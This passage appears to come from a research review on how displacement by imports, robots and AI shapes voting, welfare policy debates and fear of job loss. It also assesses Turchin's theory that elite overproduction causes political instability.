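Chinese imports had similar political effects. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied elections from 2000 to 2016 and reported "strong though not definitive evidence" that a political realignment began in areas exposed to imports before 2016. Exposed counties moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to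 elect a liberal Democrat. They found that moderate Democrats lost out in both kinds of county.

In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same four economists calculated that Clinton would have won if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. This finding and the one for robots can both be true because Trump won each of the three decisive states by less than one percentage point. Any influence of that size could have changed the outcome, and many had nothing to do with the economy.

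*Gone For Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2021) examined how layoffs affected voting in three presidential elections. Where manufacturing layoffs were high, white voters were more likely to support Republican challengers, while Black voters were more likely to support Democrats. In surveys, white respondents, unlike people of colour, connected local factory closures with obstacles to their own advancement and with national decline. Baccini and Weymouth conclude that some white voters saw the loss of factory jobs as a threat to their group's status.

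Black and white voters responded differently to job losses, so it is risky to predict which way such losses will move voters. If voters had simply punished the party in power, Black and white voters in the same town should have moved the same way. Professionals are also a mixed group, and a displaced lawyer's political response may depend on which groups she identifies with and whom she blames.

### Digitalisation and the graduates who gained

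Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed the same British workers for years and matched them with data on how much information technology their industries installed between 1997 and 2017. Workers with middling or high levels of education gained financially from the new technology. They also became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government.

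According to Anelli and colleagues' summary, an earlier version of the work also found that workers who lost out became more likely to support the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a radical-right party. However, the data were too limited for firm conclusions about these workers.

The British study is the only one of these that mainly concerns educated workers, and it describes people who gained. Gallego and colleagues see them as a stabilising force. If AI stopped or reversed their gains, mainstream parties might lose some of their most reliable supporters, even if few graduates became radical. But people who become more content when their pay rises may not react as strongly when it falls.

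### When governments help, or stop helping

The political effect of a layoff may depend on what the government does next. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American federal programme, was set up to offer retraining, income support and relocation money to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit compared changes in the president's vote share with local job losses. Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. But between 2000 and 2004, they punished him less in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance.

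The assistance may have reduced anger. Alternatively, areas with better organised workers or more sympathetic officials may have got more applications approved, and would have reacted less angrily even without it. The programme also combined income with training, so the result cannot show which mattered.

Unemployment insurance may work in a similar way. *Risks, Costs and Labour Markets* (Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, 2016) found that in European Parliament elections, higher unemployment was associated with more far-right support only in countries where at least one of unemployment benefits and protection against dismissal was weak. That would explain why the far right did not grow in some countries that the financial crisis hit hard. But the comparison covers few countries, and they differ in many other ways.

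The best evidence on the political effects of welfare cuts comes from Britain, where the government reduced welfare spending from 2010. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), by the economist Thiemo Fetzer, compares people and areas that lost more from the cuts with those that lost less. After the cuts began, support for UKIP rose more among the harder-hit people and areas. One of the cuts reduced housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom, so Fetzer could compare people who were similar except for the size of their home.

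Fetzer concludes that Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union if there had been no austerity. As in the American election, the margin was narrow enough for a modest effect to decide the result. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, so it would have lost if two voters in 100 had switched to Remain.

The people in Fetzer's study had not necessarily lost a job. Many had older problems, such as poor health or low pay, that benefits had made easier to live with. His findings suggest that economic damage can have little effect on politics for years, until the government cuts support.

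Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and create resources that could pay for redistribution. AI should also create such resources if it raises profits, although the profits may arise in a different country from the job losses.

Compensation schemes usually help only people who have lost a job. Petrova and colleagues argue that these schemes miss most of the people whom robots harm, including those who still have a job but can no longer move up to a better one. Assistance that requires a layoff would also exclude a graduate who never found a job.

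### Cash or jobs

If AI displaces many professionals, governments could pay them or try to find them work. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues for work in Sperling (2026), in *On AI*. He criticises universal basic income, which would pay everyone the same amount, and newer proposals to give everyone an equal "AI dividend" or shares in AI companies. He accepts that governments should share out large gains from AI, but has four objections to doing it through equal payments:

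- Payments underrate the purpose, dignity and social contact that people get from work.
- Full employment gives workers bargaining power, which helps them share in productivity gains.
- Very large universal payments would probably crowd out spending on new jobs.
- They would also miss the chance to create good jobs in areas such as care, where needs go unmet.

One objection to equal payments is that they could crowd out spending on jobs. Suppose a tax on AI raised $340 billion a year. Shared equally, it would give each American about $1,000. It could instead pay for more than 4 million jobs at a full cost of $80,000 each. A displaced analyst who used to earn $100,000 would gain far more from one of those jobs, if she got one, than from the $1,000.

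Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal. With unemployment at 24.9% in 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could be much cheaper than work programmes, which had to house, feed and supervise people. Roosevelt chose the work programmes. Sperling cites a study in which men who served in one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This suggests that the programme helped the men in it, but not that it was better than spending the same money on cheques.

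Matt Bruenig, a writer on welfare policy, argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, free education and health care could make job loss fairly painless, whatever the cause. He points out that Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. He thinks taxes and more public ownership could deal with concentrated wealth. He also doubts that a few AI companies will take a huge share of national income, because hundreds of models compete and many are free to download.

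Bruenig cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. Sperling would probably see that as support for his case, but it is weak evidence of what would keep people content after they lost their jobs, because "good-paying jobs" is an attractive answer when the question does not mention the cost or the kind of work.

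Most other proposals combine the two approaches:

- Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) concentrates on financial support because it considers that easier to provide, but says support alone is not enough and governments should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment.
- The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants a new unemployment programme that would make job loss less frightening. Edwards, in *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, adds that AI threatens well-paid jobs with benefits, which are already too rare in the United States.
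- Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes wage insurance for older workers who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. If such a scheme covered half the difference, a 56-year-old who went from $120,000 to $70,000 would receive $25,000 a year for a limited time.
- The congressman Greg Casar, in an article for The American Prospect, would tax AI providers and spend the money on creating jobs. He argues that taxing wages but not AI rewards firms for replacing people.

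*The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) discusses national service, which could give experience to young people who cannot get a first job without it. For an aspiring lawyer, though, a year of service would substitute for junior legal work only if employers later valued it.

Neither Margalit nor Fetzer compared payments with jobs, so the political evidence cannot settle the dispute, though it does suggest that losing support makes discontent worse. The German research on status discordance gives some support to Sperling, since its results held among people with the same income. But a lawyer who took a public job well below their former position would still face a gap in status. Finding people work would help politically only if they saw it as a reasonable replacement.

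### Why professionals may react differently

Robots and imports mostly displaced factory workers, who differ from professionals in ways that could weaken or strengthen the political reaction.

A 50-year-old lawyer usually has savings, so a layoff may take longer to hurt her and hurt her less. But so far AI seems to have most affected the hiring of young people, who have had little time to save. Unemployment insurance also replaces a smaller share of a professional's income. If a state pays half of a worker's previous wage, up to $600 a week, someone who earned $50,000 a year gets 50% of their old pay, while someone who earned $150,000 gets about 21%.

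**Place.** Closing a car plant can ruin a town, including its shops and tax base. Professionals tend to live in large cities with many kinds of employer, which rarely depend on a single law firm. Discontent is also less likely to change who wins in a city that already votes 70% for one party than in a closely divided state such as Michigan. But AI could affect the same professions in every city at once, and studies that compare places would miss most of that effect because few places would be untouched.

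Displaced factory workers often stopped voting, which limited their influence. Graduates vote more, so their discontent is more likely to show up in election results. It may also reach politicians through professional associations, which can lobby for limits on AI.

Professionals are already less likely than production workers to vote for the radical right. After adjusting for robot exposure and values, Anelli and colleagues found that production workers were about 6 percentage points more likely than managers to do so. Clerks were less than 2 points more likely than managers, and people in social and cultural professions, such as teaching, were about 1 point less likely. A similar shock could shift support by a similar amount in each group and still leave large gaps between them.

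Some evidence does include graduates. Robots damaged their career prospects about as much as other people's. Petrova and colleagues found that in areas where career prospects were one standard deviation worse, Trump's vote share in 2016 was about 0.67 points higher, after adjusting for the Republican vote in 2012. They are cautious about whether worse prospects caused this, and because the result is for whole areas, it cannot show whether it was graduates who changed their votes.

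Few studies follow people through a job loss, and those that do seldom single out professionals. In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), Margalit surveyed the same Americans repeatedly over four years, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Losing a job made people much more supportive of welfare spending, and the shift was larger among Republicans than Democrats. The shift faded as their employment improved. That is reassuring if displaced professionals soon find comparable work, but fewer of them will in a profession that is shrinking permanently.

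Before the twentieth century, machines sometimes replaced skilled workers. Anelli and colleagues note that nineteenth-century factories let workers with little training make goods that had once required a craftsman. In Britain, according to Frey and colleagues, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%, and the incomes of hand-loom weavers collapsed. Workers sent Parliament many petitions against machines, and some smashed the machines. Unlike most of these workers, displaced professionals today can vote, so they have less reason to riot as long as they believe elections could improve their position.

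## The politics of workers who feel threatened by AI

Far more workers fear losing a job to AI than say they have lost one. People who expect AI to damage their industry are also more pessimistic about its effect on politics, but surveys have not yet shown that this fear leads people to vote for populists. Experiments that deliberately raise this fear produce small changes in opinion, and in the one that checked two months later, the change had disappeared.

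### How fear can come first

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may change their votes, or stop voting, while they are still on full pay. The Finnish surveys of expected status loss also suggested this.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The argument is conceptual and includes no data on job fears, and the comparison is loose, because a worker can't bring about her own replacement by worrying about it.

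Fear of losing a job could still harm the economy. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that workers spend less when they expect a layoff. If enough workers did this at once, firms would sell less and might cut jobs that AI cannot do.

### The gap between fear and experience

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon reports in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* on a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to AI. Three per cent of this sample is fewer than 40 people, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%.

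The survey probably misses some losses. It covered only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost work to AI and not found another job. Graduates who were never hired would answer no because they had not lost a job, although slower hiring seems to be the main way AI has affected young workers. Workers may also blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, or not know that AI played a part.

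The share of laid-off workers who blame AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, compares two surveys. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. In a July poll of 1,000 laid-off Americans, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it.

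Hartley and colleagues asked American workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20% overall, 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

Workers' answers varied widely around these averages. Among workers who used AI, 40% put the risk below 5%. If their answers averaged 2%, the other 60% must have averaged about 40%. Fear of AI is therefore strong among some workers rather than mild among all of them.

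Workers' perceived 20% risk of losing a job to AI is over two years, or about 11% a year. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their risk of losing a job for any reason at 13% a year. Hartley and colleagues say that the 20% rivals the perceived risk from all causes, but they compare a two-year figure with a one-year figure. The fear is still large, given that layoffs and job advertisements in exposed occupations show no significant response to AI.

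People who use AI more are more afraid of it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers who used AI ten more hours a week estimated the risk 3.2 points higher on average. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their main tasks. Fear of replacement could also lead people to use AI more to keep up.

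Young Americans have become more worried about AI's effect on jobs and are no longer more hopeful than people aged 30 to 64. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Will AI mean fewer jobs in the United States over 20 years? | 63% to 74% said yes, depending on age |
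| Jacobs (four countries) | Is AI at least somewhat likely to replace your job within ten years? | 37% of workers said yes |
| Hartley and colleagues | What is the chance that you will lose your job to AI within two years? | 20% on average |
| Dixon | Have you lost a job to AI since 2023? | About 3% said yes |

The figures are lower when people are asked about themselves rather than the country, and about the past rather than the distant future. Part of the gap therefore comes from differences in the questions. The gap does not prove the fears wrong either, because a forecast for 2028 can be right even if little had happened by 2026.

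Employers have overestimated the speed of change too. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of the people surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Even so, 39% expected a reduction in the following year. Workers who hear such forecasts from their own managers have some reason to be afraid.

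### Threat and politics in four countries

The most detailed evidence on how these fears relate to politics comes from Jacobs's survey of Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI developer with which Jacobs is affiliated, supported the survey.

Jacobs expected people who work for more than money to react more strongly to the threat of AI. Workers rated the importance of eight aspects of work, and he sorted them into four profiles by the kind of reward they rated highest:

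- **Intrinsic (33%):** purpose, learning and contributing to society.
- **Transactional (26%):** pay and benefits.
- **Community (23%):** belonging and meeting people.
- **Status-driven (17%):** recognition from others.

Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one kind of reward. Jacobs put them in the rarest of those profiles, so many people classified as intrinsic or status-driven cared just as much about pay. The profiles varied little with income but more by country, with 38% of American workers classified as transactional, compared with 19% of Danes.

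He measured threat by asking respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely AI was to replace their job within ten years. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. As a second measure, he asked whether AI would harm the quality and number of jobs in their industry.

The two measures are linked to political views in opposite directions. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. In the middle columns, a positive number means a more pessimistic view of AI's effect on national politics, also in standard deviations.

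| Profile | Expects AI to take own job: view of AI's political effect | Expects harm to own industry: view of AI's political effect | Expects harm to own industry: odds of a right-wing or populist vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | −0.08 | +0.41 | No clear difference |
| Intrinsic | −0.19 | +0.54 | About 18% lower |
| Community | −0.22 | +0.51 | No clear difference |
| Status-driven | −0.30 | +0.48 | About 13% lower |

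People who expected AI to take their own job were less worried about its effect on politics. Many were optimists. Among those who expected to be replaced, about half of the intrinsic, community and status-driven workers thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers. If heavy users are both more impressed by AI and more aware that it could do their job, as Hartley and colleagues' results suggest, then a measure of whether people expect AI to take their job will reflect enthusiasm as well as fear.

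Expecting AI to harm the industry looks more like a grievance. People who expected this were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and the link was slightly stronger among those who worked for more than money, as Jacobs had predicted. But the survey used similar questions for industries and politics, so someone who dislikes AI would tend to answer both negatively. In Britain, people who expected harm also believed more strongly that the political system is rigged, but this link was not reliably stronger among those who worked for more than money.

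None of this translated into more support for right-wing or populist parties. Expecting to lose one's own job had no clear link with voting intention in any profile, and where expecting harm to one's industry was linked to voting intention, it was linked to less support for these parties. In Western Europe, by contrast, robots increased their support. One possible reason for the difference is that the right was in power in the United States and India in 2026, so discontented workers there might have turned against it. People who already lean left may also be quicker to expect harm from AI.

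In the British data, white-collar workers who felt more threatened were further left on economic questions, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Manual and service workers showed no such pattern. The white-collar result resembles the German finding that disappointed graduates may lean left, although "white-collar" here includes clerks and sales staff as well as professionals.

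All these results are correlations from one survey, so they cannot show whether fear of AI changes people's politics or whether disillusioned people are more likely to see AI as a threat. Jacobs makes no claim either way. The Indian sample came from an online panel in which 77% had degrees, so it is a poor guide to Indian workers in general.

### What happens when people hear that AI threatens jobs

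*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a statement in which an invented politician predicted that AI and automation would bring new jobs, fewer jobs or an uncertain mixture, and promised matching policies. Others read nothing. The table shows differences from the people who read nothing, in percentage points.

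| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Among participants shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by about 11 percentage points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but the effect in Germany was too small to distinguish from zero. The statement did not make participants more willing to act, and only about 3% of all participants actually signed a petition.

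Pessimism did not lead to a particular demand for redistribution either. All three statements, even the one predicting a boom, raised support for it slightly and by similar amounts. Thinking about AI may have been enough to raise support. None of the nine policies concerned immigration, so the experiment cannot show whether fear of AI makes people want fewer immigrants. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences.

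Fear of AI may also affect trust in democracy. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology than those who thought it creates them (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*). In the same paper's experiments, with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, participants told that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy, and less willingness to engage politically with AI, than those told it creates them.

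The reported comparison is between two messages, so bad news could be lowering trust or good news could be raising it. The fall in engagement also points towards withdrawal rather than revolt. In an LMU Munich press release, Granulo suggests that people might respond better if they heard that democratic choices can still shape AI's future.

Other warnings have had almost no effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported retraining or a basic income.

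Battiston and colleagues summarise an unpublished experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for traditional redistribution. If this result holds up, professionals who feel threatened by AI may ask the government to protect their jobs before they ask for redistribution.

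Information can also reduce fear. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found in surveys in the United States and Germany that most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading research-based information on the likely effects reduced these concerns. The research began before ChatGPT, and the same information might be less reassuring now.

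Whether any such effect lasts is still uncertain. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (Okubo and Wagner, 2026) describes a plan to survey members of a Japanese panel again in early 2027, without giving them more information, to see whether any changes in their views on AI and policy have lasted.

### Underemployed graduates

Underemployed graduates have already experienced something like what AI might do to many more people. The sociologist Yao Lu and two colleagues describe them in a call for journal articles, Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*, as highly educated, with high expectations but the insecurity usually associated with less educated workers.

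Lu's recent research with Li and Ciocca Eller, which the call cites, concerns work: how hard it is for graduates to find jobs that match their degrees, and how early trouble affects their later careers. On politics, the editors suggest only that these experiences *may* lead to new patterns of civic engagement or disengagement. They invite researchers to study several open questions:

- How do the attitudes of struggling graduates differ from those of less educated workers, and from those of graduates who succeeded?
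- Have graduates come to feel less secure, and can their actual job outcomes explain the change? This is the gap between fear and experience again, among the people most likely to feel it.
- Do the difficulties fall mainly on graduates from poorer families, even though such graduates often gain at least as much from a degree on average?

Underemployment among recent American graduates has been around 40% for decades, so it cannot by itself explain a recent change in their politics. The number of underemployed graduates may still have grown, because more people now have degrees. If graduates went from 25% to 40% of young workers and the underemployment rate stayed at 40%, underemployed graduates would go from 10% to 16% of all young workers. Recent graduates also carry more student debt than earlier graduates did, and the pay advantage of a degree has stopped growing. AI would add to an existing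 problem, which will make its separate political effect hard to detect.

### Who has organised against AI

Workers' fear of AI can change little in politics until someone organises it, and by late 2025 the main parties in the United States, Germany and Italy had barely tried. Battiston and colleagues sorted party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the parties' latest national election programmes by topic, and found that AI and automation were prominent in neither. Leaders of populist parties, such as the AfD in Germany and the Lega in Italy, did not emphasise the subject either.

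They suggest that parties hold back because nobody knows who will win and lose from AI, and because voters are not divided into two clear camps. Of the participants in their experiment who actually signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. They also cite Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who found that promising to protect workers wins candidates less support when the threat is new technology than when it is offshoring. Populists who want anxious workers' votes may therefore do better by talking about foreigners than about AI.

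Unions have had more success in a few industries. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot require writers to use it. Screenwriters are skilled professionals with a strong union, which few American lawyers, analysts or programmers have.

In 2026, much of the American campaigning came from progressive groups that speak mainly for lower-paid workers. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports on a poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters for one such group, Working Families Power. The poll found that 73% worried AI would lead to job losses in the country and 62% worried it would affect them or people close to them. Campaign groups tend to commission polls about the problems they want to solve, so these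 polls are better evidence of what the groups want than of how strongly voters feel. Progressive politicians have proposed a tax on AI and a plan for public ownership.

Professionals' interests are more mixed. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), a poll for another progressive group, the Groundwork Collaborative, found that about half of white-collar workers used AI at least a few times a month. According to Semafor, most workers earning $100,000 or more did not expect AI to make their jobs better, but 40% did, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. A law firm's partners may gain from software that replaces its trainees, which makes it hard for the profession to unite against AI.

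## The theory that too many educated aspirants cause instability

Discontented professionals pose little threat to a government unless some of them organise. Peter Turchin thinks they will, because people who trained for elite positions and failed to get them make unusually capable rebels. He calls a surplus of people seeking elite positions "elite overproduction". In 2010 he forecast growing unrest in the United States and western Europe, and demonstrations and riots then increased. But his index of instability does not count professional jobs, so the forecast is weak evidence for his claims about AI. Other researchers have found that educated people with poor job prospects are more likely to protest, while education in general tends to lower the risk of armed conflict.

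### Population growth and surplus elites

The theory started with the sociologist Jack Goldstone. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls working as a teaching assistant on a demography course in 1978, while a graduate student at Harvard. The American baby boom, with its surge of young people, crowded job market, growing number of students and government deficit, looked to him like a milder version of what had preceded revolutions. He found in the population histories then available that populations had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion from 1500 to 1900. They barely grew in the periods without major revolts, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760.

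Goldstone reasoned that population growth strains a farming society in several ways at once. Workers compete for jobs and land, so wages fall and rents rise. Elite families have more sons seeking office, but the number of offices does not keep up. Larger armies and higher costs drain the treasury. Because these strains share a cause, they coincide more often than they would by chance, which would explain why revolts cluster in particular periods.

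Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the proposal. Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. He carried on, and in 1986 published an index that rose before the English Revolution of the 1640s. According to *A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023), his 1991 book applied the index to the French Revolution, the fall of China's Ming dynasty and the European revolutions of 1848, among others.

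Turchin adapted this structural-demographic theory to industrial economies. In his version, wages grow more slowly than the economy when labour is plentiful, and employers keep the difference. More people therefore become rich, and they and their children compete for posts whose number grows only as fast as the population. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who turn against the system and find followers among badly paid workers.

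In Turchin's theory, the surplus of aspirants appears because too many people move up, whereas AI would create one by removing positions, without anyone having risen first. Goldstone has also linked unrest to blocked mobility. In an ECPS interview, *Professor Goldstone*, he names stagnant mobility among the things that leave people deeply dissatisfied. Both routes could produce the same number of frustrated people, but the historical cases mostly involve too many people moving up.

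### How the index works

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, defines a Political Stress Indicator, written Ψ, as the product of three components:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

| Component | Formula | American data |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share aged 20 to 29 | Production workers' pay divided by GDP per person; census figures |
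| Elite mobilisation potential | (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts) | Mostly calculated from wages |
| State fiscal distress | (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government | Treasury figures; Pew surveys since 1958 |

Relative elite income is the average income of elites divided by GDP per person. The model assumes that elites share whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, so each of them gets less as their number grows.

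The table uses a hypothetical country where 20,000 people want an elite post and there are 10,000 posts. Everything else stays the same, and the index starts at 100.

| Aspirants | Posts | Aspirants per post | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 400 |

The index is more sensitive to growth in the number of aspirants than to a fall in the number of posts. Halving the posts doubles the index, even if the number of aspirants stays the same. Doubling the aspirants quadruples it, because there are twice as many people per post and average elite income halves.

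Turchin multiplies the three components together, which he presents as an assumption. Compared with adding them, multiplying gives more weight to moderate trouble in all three components relative to severe trouble in one. Suppose country A scores 3, 1 and 1, and country B scores 1.6 on each. B looks less stable if the scores are multiplied (about 4.1 against 3), but A looks less stable if they are added (5 against 4.8).

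The formula also gives every term the same proportional weight, so a 10% fall in the share of people in their twenties lowers the index by 10%, just as a 10% fall in national debt relative to GDP does. When a reader pointed out that America has no large cohort of angry youth, Turchin agreed that the latest youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s but replied that it is not the most important driver. In the formula, however, one driver can matter more than another only if it changes by a larger percentage.

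In his main American case, Turchin found no fiscal crisis before the Civil War, so he held the fiscal component constant and used the other two. The resulting index fell until about 1830, began rising after 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s. This pattern fits the history well, but the case also implies that a state can break down without running short of money.

### Counting the elite

Turchin did not count modern America's elites directly. He calculated the change in their share of the population from wages:

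change in elite share = μ₀ × (w₀ − w) ÷ w

Here w is the relative wage, w₀ is the level at which as many people leave the elite as enter it, and μ₀ sets how quickly the elite grows or shrinks as w moves away from w₀. When wages fall behind the economy, w drops below w₀ and the elite grows. The calculation implies that the elite's share of the population roughly tripled after 1980.

He checked this against data on wealth and elections. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million, in 1995 dollars, rose from 2.9% to 6.3%, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29% to 1.26%. His estimate lies between these two increases, though the period ended near the top of a housing boom, which made many homeowners millionaires.

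The figures on candidates are weaker evidence for the theory. Turchin reports that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54% between 2000 and 2010, and for the Senate by 61%. But most of that growth came in 2010. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of House candidates grew by only 12%, and the number of Senate candidates fell from 191 to 168. Both numbers were lower in 2012 than in 2010. One unusual election could produce this pattern without a long build-up of frustrated aspirants.

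### The argument about AI

Turchin's argument about AI depends on who would lose their jobs. The combustion engine cut the number of American horses from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, and there was no political reaction, because horses have no social power. Turchin thinks displaced professionals would have far more social power than earlier victims of automation, because they can organise.

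He considers recent law graduates the most dangerous group. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Reported starting salaries have split into two clusters, with about a quarter near $190,000, about half near $60,000 and almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower cluster owe $160,000 or more. If AI takes over much of the work of junior lawyers, more graduates will end up in the lower cluster or without legal work.

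Turchin lists Robespierre, Lenin, Castro, Lincoln and Gandhi as evidence that lawyers make effective rebels. But even if many revolutionary leaders were lawyers, it does not follow that many frustrated lawyers become revolutionaries. Lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, and Turchin calls a law degree the surest route to office for Americans who are not very rich. Lincoln had a successful legal practice and led the government against the rebels in the Civil War. Lawyers are also less exposed to AI than many other office workers, so law may not be the first profession to shrink.

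The index does not capture this argument well. Its "posts" are government jobs, so it does not change when a private law firm stops hiring. It also averages elite income. Suppose nine lawyers and one owner share a surplus of 40, an average of 4 each. If AI lets the owner take half of what the lawyers earned, the average and the index stay the same, although the nine lawyers are worse off. Turchin recognises that a few elites can pull ahead while others fall behind, but he leaves this gap out of the formula.

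We could adapt the index by replacing government posts with professional ones. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, about a fifth of cognitive jobs disappear by 2030. If the number of aspirants stayed the same, the index would rise by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). But the tripling of the elite since 1980 would already have raised it ninefold, before allowing for the larger surplus that elites had to share. By Turchin's numbers, AI would therefore add modestly to pressures that had already grown far more without causing a civil war.

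His case for AI as a special danger must therefore rest on the speed of the shock and on how well graduates organise, which the formula leaves out. He expects the shock within roughly a decade, while the index moves over several decades. He said remedies could include jobs created by the state, people leaving the rat race, and an end to what he calls the "wealth pump", which moves income from workers to the rich.

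### 1848 and the Arab Spring

Turchin claims that a surplus of young people with advanced degrees was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011. He cites only Goldstone's 1991 book, which came out 20 years before the Arab Spring.

His claim about 1848 goes further than Goldstone's account. Goldstone traces the upheavals to population growth, which affected workers, elites and governments together, and cites earlier historians who emphasised the large number of young people. Failed harvests and high food prices in the years just before 1848 also contributed. Ambitious young men without posts may well have led many of the revolts, but that does not make them the main cause.

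There is much better evidence on the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor show in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* that eight of the 20 countries with the largest gains in schooling between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League. In Egypt, average schooling among people aged 15 and over rose from 2.6 to 7.1 years, and in Tunisia from 3.2 to 7.3. Unemployment was also high in most of the countries with large protests. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had low unemployment and no mass protests.

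These averages describe a population that had gained basic and some secondary education, not a surplus of people with advanced degrees. However, some evidence suggests that skilled workers had particularly poor prospects. College-educated Egyptians who moved to the United States earned more than 13 times as much as similar people who stayed, compared with ten times for those with at most a secondary education. In Jordan and Morocco, which had less upheaval, the gain from moving was no larger for college-educated people, though this comparison covers only a few countries.

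The uprisings also involved many people who were simply poor. In an April 2011 poll in Egypt, 28% of respondents said they had taken part in the protests. Of these, 64% gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy. Many people wrongly believed that Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the uprisings, was an unemployed graduate, which suggests how familiar jobless graduates were.

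### Schooling without matching jobs

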